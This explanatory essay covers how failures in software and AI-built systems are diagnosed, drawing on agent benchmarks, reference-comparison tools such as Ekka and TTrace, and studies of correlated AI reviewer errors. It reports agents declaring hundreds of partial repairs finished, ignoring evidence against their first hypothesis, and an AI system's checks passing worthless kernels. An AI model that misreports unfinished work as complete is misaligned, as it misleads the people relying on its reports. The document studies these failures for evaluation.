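Engineers often have to diagnose a running service before anyone knows which program is at fault. They work from logs, metrics such as response times, and traces that follow a request from one service to the next. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) describes a test of this work that the company built with IBM. Agents get frozen snapshots of 59 incidents and must name the components that caused each one. An agent that misses any root cause scores zero for that attempt. Otherwise, its score is the share of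 the components it named that were true causes, so an agent that named the only true cause and one false one would earn 50%.

In late November 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol led Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. The best score in May was 47%. In May, longer investigations did not produce better answers. GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. Artificial Analysis found that models that kept investigating tended to add symptoms to their lists of causes.

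*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 failures in live systems, where an agent can query the service and watch it respond. The best diagnosis rate was 72.6%, for the coding agent Claude Code with the older model Sonnet 4.6. That rate fell to 62.6% when the researchers added the brief, harmless disturbances that any busy service has. The agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the failure they were looking for. In several cases they found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it did not fit the anomaly they were pursuing.

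Unfamiliar failures were much harder to diagnose. Without the added disturbances, Claude Code diagnosed 74.5% of the failures taken from older benchmarks but only 38.5% of the 13 new types. In one of these, a disk occasionally failed to return data. Claude Code and a specialised agent called Stratus blamed the application's error handling, and neither proposed examining the disk in any run.

Claude Code also restored the service in 54% of the runs where its diagnosis was wrong, compared with 84% where it was right. About a fifth of its successful repairs came with a wrong diagnosis.

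*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test that scores newer models on repairs. It gave agents an hour to repair each of 20 broken services, then checked that the repair survived continued traffic and, depending on the task, a restart or a repeat of the original trigger. Averaged over all reasoning settings, Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts and Opus 5.5 in 54%. Raising the effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the average success rate of eight models only from 39.2% to 43.8%, while the cost more than doubled. Agents also stopped too soon on tasks with several faults, carrying out only part of the necessary repair in 595 attempts. They declared 549 of those finished, and 15 passed.

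A correct answer can also rest on an incomplete investigation. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) scores whether an agent gathered the evidence for its conclusion and connected it in causal order. Fu and colleagues report that on this benchmark, root-cause accuracy was 76%, while the score for complete evidence was 38%. Someone who receives a diagnosis without complete evidence has no good way to tell whether the agent established the cause or guessed it.

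### A procedure for the investigation

None of these studies tested a complete procedure. The steps below follow from the failures they found.

#### What to collect

The most useful evidence is what nobody can recover by reading the code. For the bird app, this includes the weekly accuracy and loss, the week's code changes, the software versions, the photographs the model now gets wrong, and a saved batch of training pictures exactly as the model received them. Anyone who displays that batch will see blue robins. Of these items, the company is least likely to have the saved batch, so the training program should save one routinely, before anything fails.

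The evidence bundle should cover the layers below the application, such as disks, memory and the network, because agents may otherwise not check them. It should also record what still works. For example, if last week's model still scores 92% on the test photographs, the photographs and the code that loads them are probably intact.

A one-page summary with the raw logs attached is better than the logs alone. Each item in the summary needs a time and a source, and observations should be kept separate from hypotheses. If "the model is overfitting" is listed as a fact alongside "test accuracy fell by 11 points", the diagnostician may start from that hypothesis. The summary should also include names from error messages and note where they appeared. If an engineer has a hunch about which file is at fault, it is better to share it with some runs and withhold it from others.

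For an AI-built system, the bundle should also include the instructions people gave the builder, since these may be the only record of what the code was supposed to do. The builder's notes on its changes are worth including as claims to check, because they can leave out errors the builder didn't notice. For example, if the builder had noticed that its new loader reversed the colours, it would presumably have fixed it.

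#### How to keep rival hypotheses apart

Jiang and colleagues suggest gathering evidence on each hypothesis separately, because alternatives are hard to compare within one long session. One way to do this is to ask the diagnostician for several possible causes in different parts of the system before it reads much code. A separate, fresh session then investigates each cause with the same bundle, without seeing the other sessions' conclusions. Each session should return the chain of events from fault to symptom, with a log entry or line of code for every step, and a list of observations that its explanation does not cover.

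A person or another session can then compare the results side by side. For the bird app, the comparison might look like this:

| Possible cause | What it explains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Loss falls while test accuracy drops | Why it began this week, when training was no longer than usual |
| Wrong labels on the new pictures | The timing of the drop | Why the loss fell as smoothly as usual |
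| Damaged test photographs | The normal loss | Why last week's model still scores 92% on them |
| The rewritten loader | The timing and the normal loss | What exactly the loader does to the pictures |

The last column shows what to investigate next. To check the loader, someone can display a picture. An experiment that distinguishes between the remaining causes is better evidence than further argument about them.

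#### How many fresh runs to make

Three fresh runs are a reasonable default for checking whether a diagnosis is stable. If a model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, three independent runs will produce both answers 63% of the time, and five runs will do so 83% of the time. Five may be worth the money when a wrong repair would be expensive.

Running the same model again is a poor way to find a cause it keeps missing. When Jiang and colleagues used the answer key to pick the best of Astra's three attempts on each bug, coverage rose only from 72.6% to 76.5%. If 72.6% were the chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed 98% of the time. Coverage isn't quite the same as a chance of success, but the gap is so large that most of Astra's misses must recur from one run to the next. Agreement between runs of one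 model is therefore weak evidence that they are right, since they may all miss the same cause.

Running sessions from different starting points is better than repeating one run. One session can begin with the symptom and work backwards, another with the latest code changes, and another with the data or the hardware.

#### When to reopen the search

The search should resume if the runs give conflicting results, if a step in the explanation lacks evidence, or if the explanation doesn't account for an important observation. A partial improvement, like the one the bird app got from the early stop, is also a reason to continue.

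If a diagnosis places the fault only in the part of the system suspected in the incident report, the AI system should investigate once more, even if the diagnosis seems convincing. For ZooKeeper-2845, it would have helped to ask for a search outside the quorum directory for anything that could have left the server in that state. The additional investigation should run in a new session that receives the evidence and a list of what the earlier sessions ruled out and why, but not their favoured explanation.

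If two or three searches in different directions find nothing new, the investigation probably needs more evidence. The company can then restore the old version if it has one, add logging where the competing explanations differ, and wait for the failure to recur. In the meantime, the report should state that the cause is unknown.

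## Comparing the failing system with a trusted reference

An agent that blames the wrong part of a system often finishes without seeing any evidence against its answer. A reference implementation, a second version of the system that engineers trust to be correct, can supply such evidence. In differential debugging, engineers run both versions on the same input, record what each produces at every step, and look for the first step where the results differ.

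In the bird app, the old data loader can serve as the reference for the new one. An engineer passes one photograph of a robin through both and prints the colour of a single point on its breast after each step. Both loaders read the same bytes from disk, but when they unpack them into amounts of red, green and blue, the old loader gives (180, 60, 40) and the new one gives (40, 60, 180). Later steps differ too, but only because red and blue are already swapped. The engineer can conclude that the fault must be in the unpacking step without needing a theory about overfitting.

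### Why silent errors call for a reference

Often the only sign of a silent error is a lower score, which rules out very few causes. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 70 resolved silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two open-source serving frameworks (programs that run a finished language model and return its answers to users). The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was a drop in accuracy on a benchmark. The causes were in the framework's general logic (30.6%), the code that defines each model (25.5%), the low-level routines that run on the graphics chips (24.5%) and numerical rounding (19.4%).

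A benchmark score is a single number at the end of a long computation, whereas a reference provides an expected result at hundreds of points along the way. In about half of the 70 cases, developers already used another framework as a reference, usually comparing it with the failing one by hand. But they have little time for such work on a project that changes as fast as vLLM. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) reports that the project accepted 1,918 changes in June 2026, or 64 a day.

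References also help catch silent errors in training. *Plumbline* (2026) describes a system in which coding agents at Amazon check training runs. The system found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. Checks that compared one part of training with a trusted reference were the first to find 29 of those 32. The count excludes silent errors that every check missed, so the share of all silent errors that these comparisons catch is probably lower.

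### A sandwich order that came to $100

An error in vLLM, number 17689 in its public list, affected Google's language model Gemma 3. Gu and colleagues gave the model a word problem about a sandwich order. In Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used library that served as the reference, the model gave the correct total of $29. In vLLM, it gave $100. It had wrongly added up the food as 15 + 15 + 15, and its figures did not add up to $100. No error message appeared, and the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, fell by nearly 30%.

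The fault was in attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier words as it processes each new one. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a repeating pattern of five layers with a sliding window, which limits how much earlier text a layer can use, followed by one layer that can use all of it. vLLM applied the window to every layer. *Ekka* (2026) reports that developers needed three months to trace the drop in accuracy to this setting.

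### How Ekka finds the first lasting difference

Ekka, built by Gu and colleagues, automates this comparison. An engineer gives it the model, a prompt that shows the failure, and the settings of both frameworks, and tells it which framework to trust. Ekka runs the prompt through both frameworks and records the order in which the components run and their activations (the arrays of numbers that each component passes on). A language model then works through three stages.

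#### Matching the components

Hugging Face and vLLM divide the same computation differently. Attention begins by calculating a query, key and value, which Hugging Face does in three separate components and vLLM does in one. Shared component names can also be misleading. Both frameworks have a component called RotaryEmbedding, which helps the model keep track of word order, but the Hugging Face version only computes a set of angles, while the vLLM version also applies them.

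Ekka first compresses the model's thousands of repeated parts into an outline short enough for the AI model to read. The AI model then pairs up components a few at a time and can look up the code of any whose name is ambiguous. A validator, an ordinary program, rejects pairs that include nonexistent components. It also requires the AI model to match every component or give a reason for leaving it out.

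#### Lining up the numbers

Matched components may still arrange their results differently. For example, Hugging Face stores the query, key and value in three arrays of widths 1,024, 512 and 512, while vLLM stores them in one array of width 2,048. The AI model writes a few lines of Python to join the three arrays into one like vLLM's. It can use tools that search for matching numbers and a library of examples from models that run correctly in both frameworks.

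An AI model aligning the outputs of the bird app's two loaders might mistake the reversed colours for a harmless difference in layout and write code to reorder them. The comparison would then miss the fault. Ekka's validator would not catch this, because during a diagnosis it checks only that the two results have the same format and shape. It is therefore worth having an engineer read the alignment code, which is usually short.

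#### Measuring the error

Even two correct programs rarely produce identical numbers. To save time and memory, language models run in low precision, which keeps only a few digits of each number, and the rounding errors build up from layer to layer. No fixed limit on the difference would suit every component. Ekka instead compares the failing system's error with the error that rounding alone causes in the reference:

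R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε)

R is the error ratio. X_T is the output of a component in the failing system (the target) at low precision. X_R is the output of the matching component in the reference at the same low precision, and Y_R is the reference's output at full precision. Double bars around a list of numbers mean the square root of the sum of their squares. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

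Suppose a component outputs two numbers, and the reference gives (3.00, 4.00) at full precision and (3.03, 3.96) at low precision. The rounding error has length √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. If the target gives (3.04, 4.03), its error is also 0.05, so R, the ratio of the target's error to the rounding error, is 1. If the target gives (3.30, 4.40), its error is 0.50 and R is 10, above Ekka's threshold of 1.5. Deep in the model, though, the reference's rounding error might also be 0.50, and the same target error would then give an R of 1.

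In practice, correct and faulty components had very different ratios. Gu and colleagues measured correct components in nine combinations of model and frameworks, and in each combination at least 99% of them had ratios of 1.41 or less. The faulty components in nine real errors had ratios from 3.13 to 1,093.75. A higher ratio doesn't mean a worse failure, however, since the component with the lowest of these ratios, 3.13, made Gemma 3 produce garbage.

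#### Finding where the rise begins

A faulty component passes its wrong numbers on, so later components tend to have high ratios even if their own code is correct. A mistake in lining up the numbers usually affects only one comparison. Ekka looks for the first component where the ratio becomes high and stays high afterwards. For example, in the made-up sequence 1.0, 0.9, 6.2, 1.1, 1.0, 17.0, 15.4, 16.1, the 6.2 is probably a mistake in lining up the numbers, and the component with 17.0 is the main suspect. The AI model makes this judgement itself, following written instructions, and returns a ranked list of suspects with its reasons.

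In vLLM-17689, the faulty attention operation had a ratio of 17.00. The first five layers are supposed to use the window, so the two frameworks should agree until the sixth. An engineer who knows Gemma 3's design could work out the explanation from that position quite quickly. Ekka itself only identifies the faulty module, one of the building blocks of a model, and does not narrow the fault down to a function or a line.

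### How well Ekka did

Gu and colleagues tested Ekka on 17 real errors from vLLM and SGLang, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the AI model. An answer counted as correct if the faulty component was among its three suspects. Ekka was correct in 80% of single attempts (pass@1) and found 15 of the 17 faults at least once in five attempts (88% pass@5). Two general coding agents using the same model received the bug report, the code and a script that reproduced the failure. In single attempts, Mini-SWE-Agent scored 28 percentage points lower than Ekka, and OpenCode scored 34 points lower. A diagnosis by Ekka cost about $30 on average.

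With so few errors, the Wilson interval for 15 out of 17 is about 66% to 97%. The choice of test errors also favoured Ekka. It handles only faults in the model's own code and the low-level routines, which accounted for 36 of the 70 errors in the study. The researchers kept 12 of those 36 and left out the other 24, which they could not readily reproduce, often because the model was too large or needed hardware they lacked. The other five errors in the test came from later reports.

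Ekka also diagnosed four errors that were still open, and developers confirmed all four. One of them, which made Qwen 2 give different results in SGLang, is also among the 17, so the total is 20 separate errors. Another was in an image-generation program, which works quite differently from the text models Ekka was designed for. Gu and colleagues do not report how many open errors they tried, so the success rate on open errors is unknown.

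To find out which parts of Ekka mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and repeated the test on nine of the errors:

| Version | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full Ekka | 84% | 88% |
| Matching without code lookup | 67% | 77% |
| Matching without validation | 47% | 66% |
| Alignment without validation | 69% | 77% |
| Alignment without tools and examples | 39% | 55% |

On the same nine errors, Mini-SWE-Agent scored 60% in single attempts with no comparison method, so a badly aligned comparison was worse than just reading the code. When the AI model wrote the alignment code in one try, without checks or tools, it lined up only about 7% of the components correctly, compared with about 88% when it had all the help. A company that asks a coding agent to "compare this with the old version" and provides nothing else may get an alignment rate closer to 7%.

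Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old, and newer models may need less help. In single attempts on the nine errors, Ekka led Mini-SWE-Agent by 36 points with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 24 points with Sonnet. If the lead keeps shrinking as models improve, general agents will catch up on average, though perhaps later on faults like vLLM-17689. On that fault, Ekka with Haiku succeeded in all five attempts, Mini-SWE-Agent in one and OpenCode in none. Gu and colleagues observed that the weaker agents drifted towards irrelevant code, much like the agents that searched the wrong directory in the ZooKeeper failure.

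A measured difference also has an advantage over a written explanation for people who don't understand the failing code, because they can ask someone to run the comparison again. They still have to trust the reference, the matching and the alignment, but an engineer can check each of these without first knowing the cause of the failure.

### A compiler written by AI agents

People wrote most of the reference software in Ekka's test, and probably much of the faulty code too. An experiment at Anthropic applied the same idea to a system that AI had built from scratch. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, from early 2026, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just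 under $20,000.

The agents worked well in parallel while they had hundreds of separate tests to pass, because each could take a different one. They got stuck on the Linux kernel, which is one enormous program. If the compiled kernel failed to run, the agents could not tell which of its many files the compiler had mistranslated. All the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

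Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, as the reference. A test program compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files compiled with Claude's compiler. If it broke, the test program could switch some of those files to GCC and try again. If only one of 4,000 files were miscompiled, halving the candidates with each build would find it in about 12 builds. Because each agent started from a different random selection, the agents could now fix different bugs at the same time.

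This method swaps parts and checks whether the whole still works, so it doesn't have to match the internals of the two compilers, which have little in common. But it gives less information than Ekka, because it only identifies a file that Claude's compiler translates wrongly. An agent still has to find the faulty code in the compiler.

Halving also misses the fault when two files work separately but fail together. If they land in different halves, each half passes when tested alone. For these cases Carlini needed delta debugging, which removes smaller pieces in turn and keeps whatever combination still fails.

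GCC could not serve as a reference everywhere. Claude's compiler never produced small enough code for an early stage of booting Linux on ordinary PC processors, so it calls GCC for that stage, and a comparison there would only test GCC against itself. Carlini also reported that new features and bug fixes often broke things that had worked before, and that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do.

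#### Letting another model use the reference

The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most standard suites, but it had many faults that those tests did not reveal. Regehr (2026), whose research group makes tools that generate random test programs, cites early results in which the compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs generated by Csmith and 5 of 101 generated by YARPGen. Regehr then collected more failing programs, shrank each to a few lines, and gave them to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GCC and a second established compiler, LLVM, as references. Codex received no other guidance.

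Codex made 11 repairs. One fixed a bug in which the compiler used a shortcut for division on numbers above about 2.1 billion, where the shortcut was not valid. After the repairs, the compiler mistranslated none of about 200,000 new programs from each tool. For programs of the kind these tools generate, the remaining error rate is therefore at most about 0.0015%, with 95% confidence. The tests did not cover features of C that the tools never use.

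Codex went badly wrong once, on a test program whose behaviour the C standard leaves undefined. Two correct compilers may treat such a program differently, so the disagreement was not evidence of a fault. Regehr noticed the problem and discarded the work, but someone without a background in compilers might have accepted it. Regehr did not know whether the 11 repairs were good beyond passing tests, and did not want to find out: "I don't care to try to understand a vibe coded C compiler." (Vibe coding means letting an AI write software while paying little attention to the code.) With a good reference, one AI repaired another's system without any person having to understand the system or the repairs.

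The reference itself can be wrong. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested C compilers with Csmith over three years and found that every one silently produced wrong code for some valid programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*). As with the bird app's two loaders, a disagreement alone doesn't show which version is wrong.

### Making a reference from the system itself

A company whose system has no outside equivalent may still have a simpler version to compare it with. Developers train large models on many chips at once, so the training program must split arrays between chips and combine the results correctly. Running the same program on a single chip avoids most of that complexity. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single-chip version of a smaller model as the reference for the full system.

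One real bug made a program pick the wrong entries from the table that turns words into numbers, but only when the program split the table between chips. The loss took more than 4,000 training steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ from the reference by 3%. By comparing the intermediate arrays with the reference's, TTrace found the bug after one step, in 54 seconds. It also detected ten other known bugs in NVIDIA's training software and three new ones, all of which NVIDIA confirmed.

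To separate faults from rounding, TTrace runs the reference twice, the second time with inputs shifted by about the size of a rounding error, and measures how far the results move at each point. Its designers proved that, under assumptions about how smoothly each layer responds to small changes, this drift should grow only in proportion to the number of layers as data passes forward through the model. The bugs they plotted caused errors about 100 times the size of a rounding error, well above the drift.

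TTrace can also stop a fault from spreading by overwriting every component's input so that both versions receive identical numbers. Any component that still gives a different result is itself faulty. This is more direct than Ekka's search for a lasting rise, but TTrace's users need to know enough about the design to specify how the program is meant to split its arrays between chips.

### Where comparison stops working

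Gu and colleagues warn that Ekka is less suitable for faults that leave no stable difference to trace. Concurrency faults, like the one in ZooKeeper, are one example, because they depend on the timing of events. Two correct runs can differ, and a run with the fault can still succeed by chance. Recording every intermediate value also slows the program down, which may make the failure disappear.

A defective chip may return a wrong number only occasionally, even though the code running on it is correct. Comparing two programs would then point to whichever component was running when the error occurred. It makes more sense to run the same program with the same data on several machines and look for the one whose output differs.

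A performance fault makes a system run too slowly or use too many resources, but the numbers it produces are still right, so the error ratio stays near 1. The general method can still work if engineers compare a different quantity. *Magneton* (2025) compared the energy that different systems use for the same basic operation, such as multiplying two matrices, and found that it differed by a factor of 1.2 to 3.8. Finer comparisons produced mostly noise because the systems carry out each operation so differently.

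Comparison is hardest when the system does something new. If a team deliberately changes how attention works, its model will differ from any existing reference at that point and at every point after it, whether or not the new code is correct. The team can still check the unchanged components separately by giving both versions the same inputs, as TTrace does. But many of the problems that *Plumbline* found were in the new parts of each model, where a reference is hardest to find. The team could ask an AI to write a slow, simple version of the new part for comparison, although an AI that wrote both versions might make the same mistake in each.

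Without a reference, a checker has to work from a description of what the system should do. *LogicHunter* (2026) uses this approach to test software for building AI agents. An AI model reads the documentation, inspects the running program and runs small experiments to decide whether a surprising result is a bug. It found 40 previously unknown bugs, and developers had confirmed 30 of them and fixed 26. When it judged that something was a bug, it was right 91% of the time. If an AI built the system being tested, it may also have written the documentation, with the same misunderstandings as the code.

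## Choosing a diagnostician that does not share the builder's blind spots

A builder that misunderstands what a system should do is likely to repeat the misunderstanding in its tests and documentation. In the bird app, the model that rewrote the data loader also tested it. Its tests checked that every picture had the right size and every colour value was in range, and they exposed a few mistakes, which the model fixed. It did not test the order of the colours because it had taken the order for granted.

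When a builder tests its own system, it removes the faults it knows how to look for, so a large share of the remaining faults come from its blind spots. A diagnostician with similar training will tend to be good at finding the kinds of fault that testing has already removed.

### How often two judges miss the same fault

Suppose the builder misses a share m1 of all faults and the diagnostician misses a share m2. The chance that both miss a given fault is:

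P(both miss) = m1·m2 + ρ·√(m1(1 − m1)·m2(1 − m2))

The correlation ρ measures how closely the two judges' misses coincide. At 0 the misses are unrelated, and at 1 both judges miss exactly the same faults.

If both miss rates are 20%, the first term is 4% and the square root is 16%. The builder and the diagnostician then both miss 4% of the faults if ρ = 0, and 4% + 8% = 12% if ρ = 0.5. Since the builder lets through 20% of the faults, the diagnostician in the second case misses 12 of every 20 that reach it, or 60%. A general debugging test would measure its miss rate as 20%, which is accurate for faults in general but far too low for the ones that reach it.

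A diagnostician's ability can still matter more than how much it differs from the builder. A strong model that misses 10% of faults overall, with ρ = 0.5, would miss 40% of the faults this builder let through, while a weaker model that misses 40% overall, with ρ = 0.1, would miss about 50% of them.

### Programs written independently

Software engineers met this problem long before language models, in N-version programming. Several people or teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority's answer. This works well only if the versions rarely fail together. High cost largely confined the method to safety-critical systems, but The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with it again now that AI has made extra versions cheap.

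In 1986, Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether that condition holds. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. It had to pass 200 random tests to count as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program that had already passed several million.

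The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, and eight failed together on two of them. Judging by the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report, independent failures would have produced only about 126 tests with two or more failures.

The faults Knight and Leveson describe from single programs were ordinary slips, such as a wrong index into a list, while the shared faults were misconceptions. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases on a computer. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, allowed for an angle of 0 degrees between them but forgot 180. About half of all the faults turned up in two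 or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest, as one explanation, that compilers and tests tend to catch one person's slips but miss common misconceptions.

They studied one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degree courses. More experience may not have helped much, though, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs. Using programmers from two universities did not help either. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both.

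#### Difficulty alone makes failures coincide

It is natural to blame shared failures on shared education, or in the case of AI models on shared training data. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that there need not be any such link between the particular people involved. They gave each input a difficulty θ, the share of all programmers whose program would fail on it. If two programmers are picked at random, the chance that both fail on that input is θ². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

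P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Eckhardt and Lee concluded that failures are independent only if every input is equally difficult, because only then is the variance zero. Whenever difficulty varies, programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

The same reasoning applies to judges who look for faults. Suppose that any model misses 5% of the easy half of the faults and 35% of the hard half, for an average miss rate of 20%, as before. Two models both miss (0.05² + 0.35²)/2 = 6.25% of the faults, rather than 0.2² = 4%. Out of 100 faults, the builder lets through an average of 2.5 easy ones and 17.5 hard ones. The share of hard faults therefore rises from half of the original 100 to seven-eighths of those left for the diagnostician, which misses 31% of the faults it has to find.

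A more lopsided mix has a larger effect. If each model misses four-fifths of the faults 5% of the time and the remaining fifth 80% of the time, each still misses 20% on average, but both miss the same fault 13% of the time, slightly more than in the earlier example with ρ = 0.5. For this to happen, the same faults need only be hard for both models, so buying a second model from another company would do little to catch the hard faults.

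Testing makes each software version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off, building on Eckhardt and Lee's model.

However, the builder and the diagnostician may find different faults hard to detect. Suppose the diagnostician misses 5% of the faults that the builder misses 35% of the time, and 35% of those that the builder misses 5% of the time. They then both miss only 0.05 × 0.35 = 1.75% of the faults, which is fewer than if their misses were independent across all faults. To get closer to this result, a company has to change what makes a fault hard for the diagnostician to detect, for example by giving it evidence that the builder never had.

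### How often AI models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. For each pair, they measured how often the two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. Among 71 models on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the wrong answers would have agreed 33% of the time. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs agreed 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choices.

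Two models from the same developer agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face data but by only 2.2 points on HELM. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where agreement rose by about 5.5 points when either model was one standard deviation more accurate. More accurate models agreed more even if they came from different developers. Models from different companies can also be nearly identical. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

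These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas ρ depends on how often both are wrong. Identical wrong answers are a separate danger in diagnosis, because two models that wrongly blame the same component appear to confirm each other. Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used one model to mark the others' answers. It overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted any wrong answer it would also have given.

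Goel and colleagues, working at about the same time, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) suggests a small correction. All 37 models it examined failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions, and some questions on which nearly all of them chose the same "wrong" answer were flawed. But 160 questions are too few to explain the gap between 42% and 13%.

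Debugging is very different from answering exam questions. For code, Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, cites a study by Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen of groups of models that wrote and repaired programs. Picking the solution most models agreed on tended to select a plausible mistake they shared, while a method that favoured diverse solutions recovered up to 95% of the gain possible from a perfectly independent group. A majority vote is therefore a poor way to settle a disagreement between diagnosticians.

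### Whether a second model finds more errors

The most direct evidence on reviewers comes from *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026). Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, and then plant five errors in each. Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two of Google's Gemini models reviewed them in 900 sessions.

In the main comparison, a Claude review in a new session found 56 of the 150 errors. Adding a second Claude review raised the total to 64 (42.7%), while adding a GPT-5.4 review instead raised it to 85 (56.7%), a statistically significant difference. The first Claude review and the GPT-5.4 review missed 65 of the same errors, and the correlation between their misses (ρ) was about 0.31. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the errors but 69% of those the first Claude review had missed.

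GPT-5.4 may have improved the results because it had different blind spots or because it was the better reviewer, and the experiment can't separate the two. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors by itself in one review, as many as the two Claude reviews together. In Song's comparison, the mixed pair found only 4.1 percentage points more than two GPT-5.4 reviews, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weak outside model, didn't help and scored below Claude's review of its own work in the original conversation, though not by a significant margin. Adding a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to the mixed pair raised coverage by just 1.3 points.

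The size of the gain is also uncertain. Claude's three rounds of reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so the result depends on which rounds are paired, although even the worst mixed pair, at 44.7%, did better than the best Claude pair. An automatic matcher counted the errors each review found, partly by comparing the review's words with Korean descriptions of the errors. In the round that Song used for the main comparison, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, so the matcher may have missed some of the errors they found. When Song repeated the comparison on data from an older public benchmark, the mixed pair gained only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

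On code, the outside model, GPT-5.4, lost its lead. Song's main measure was F1, which combines the share of planted errors that a review found with the share of its reports that matched a planted error. Claude's fresh reviews of code scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4's scored 37.2%. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors (40.0% against 36.7%), but a smaller share of its reports matched one (35.6% against 46.9%). Some of the unmatched reports may have described real defects that nobody had planted.

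For a company with an AI-built system, the main limitation of Song's experiment is that Claude planted the errors on purpose, so they are not a sample of the errors it makes unknowingly and fails to catch. A different model might help more with those, but the experiment did not test this.

### Whether a reviewer needs a specification

Zietsman argues that changing the model solves only part of the problem. A reviewer that receives only the code can check whether the code is consistent with itself, but has no statement of what its owner wanted. Zietsman calls this circular and proposes an executable specification, a set of concrete requirements that a program can run as tests. For the bird app, one requirement might be "Given a photograph of a robin, the loader delivers a picture with a red breast."

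To test the argument, Zietsman planted one bug in each of several short functions and asked AI models to review them without a specification. Claude found all five textbook bugs, including a leap-year mistake, in every run. This result counts against the strongest version of the argument, because a model also judges code by what it learned in training.

Models did worse on bugs that broke the conventions of a particular trade. In all five runs, Claude missed one in a function for estimating interest rates and instead questioned whether the input was sorted. Zietsman then gave five more functions to four AI tools. One function swapped the fuel reserves required for jets and piston aircraft. Claude said the swapped figures were correct in every run, and two of the other tools also missed the bug. Changing the model helped here, because Gemini caught it every time. It did not help with another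 function, which broke a rule about medical diagnosis codes, because all four tools missed that bug.

The executable specifications caught every bug, which isn't surprising, since each one targeted a bug whose location was already known. A design mistake in one experiment is more informative. At first, the comments in the code stated the trade's convention, and Claude compared the code with the comments. These ordinary English comments served as a specification, so Zietsman had to remove them to test a review without one.

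Song's results seem to suggest the opposite. The outside models reviewed the material with the original request in some sessions and without it in others. Withholding the request changed F1 by −0.2 points for GPT-5.4, and by +2.2 and +3.0 for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Song did not test whether these changes were significant, and Flash's gain shrinks to 0.9 if one counts its failed sessions as reviews that found nothing.

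But Song withheld a written request, not an executable specification, and a reviewer could spot many of the planted errors, such as factual mistakes and contradictions, without knowing what the user had asked for. The averages also combine opposite effects. On code, GPT-5.4 scored 37.2% with the request and 29.8% without it. On presentation scripts, it scored 15.4% with the request and 25.8% without it. With only ten items of each kind, either difference could be noise, but the direction of the difference on code is consistent with Zietsman's argument.

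Both sets of results are compatible with the narrower claim that a reviewer needs a specification when neither the code nor the reviewer's training reveals what is wrong. For example, the bird app's loader stores blue first, as some widely used image software does, so it looks normal by itself. Almost any competent reviewer could find the fault if told that the model expects red first.

### Sakana AI's false speed-ups

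In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI published results from an AI-built system whose own checks had passed some worthless output. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models rewrote common machine-learning operations as CUDA kernels, small programs that run directly on NVIDIA's chips. The system compared each kernel's output with that of PyTorch, the standard library for such work. It timed the kernels that passed and used the results to develop faster ones. According to Import AI (2025), the company announced speed-ups of 10 to 100 times.

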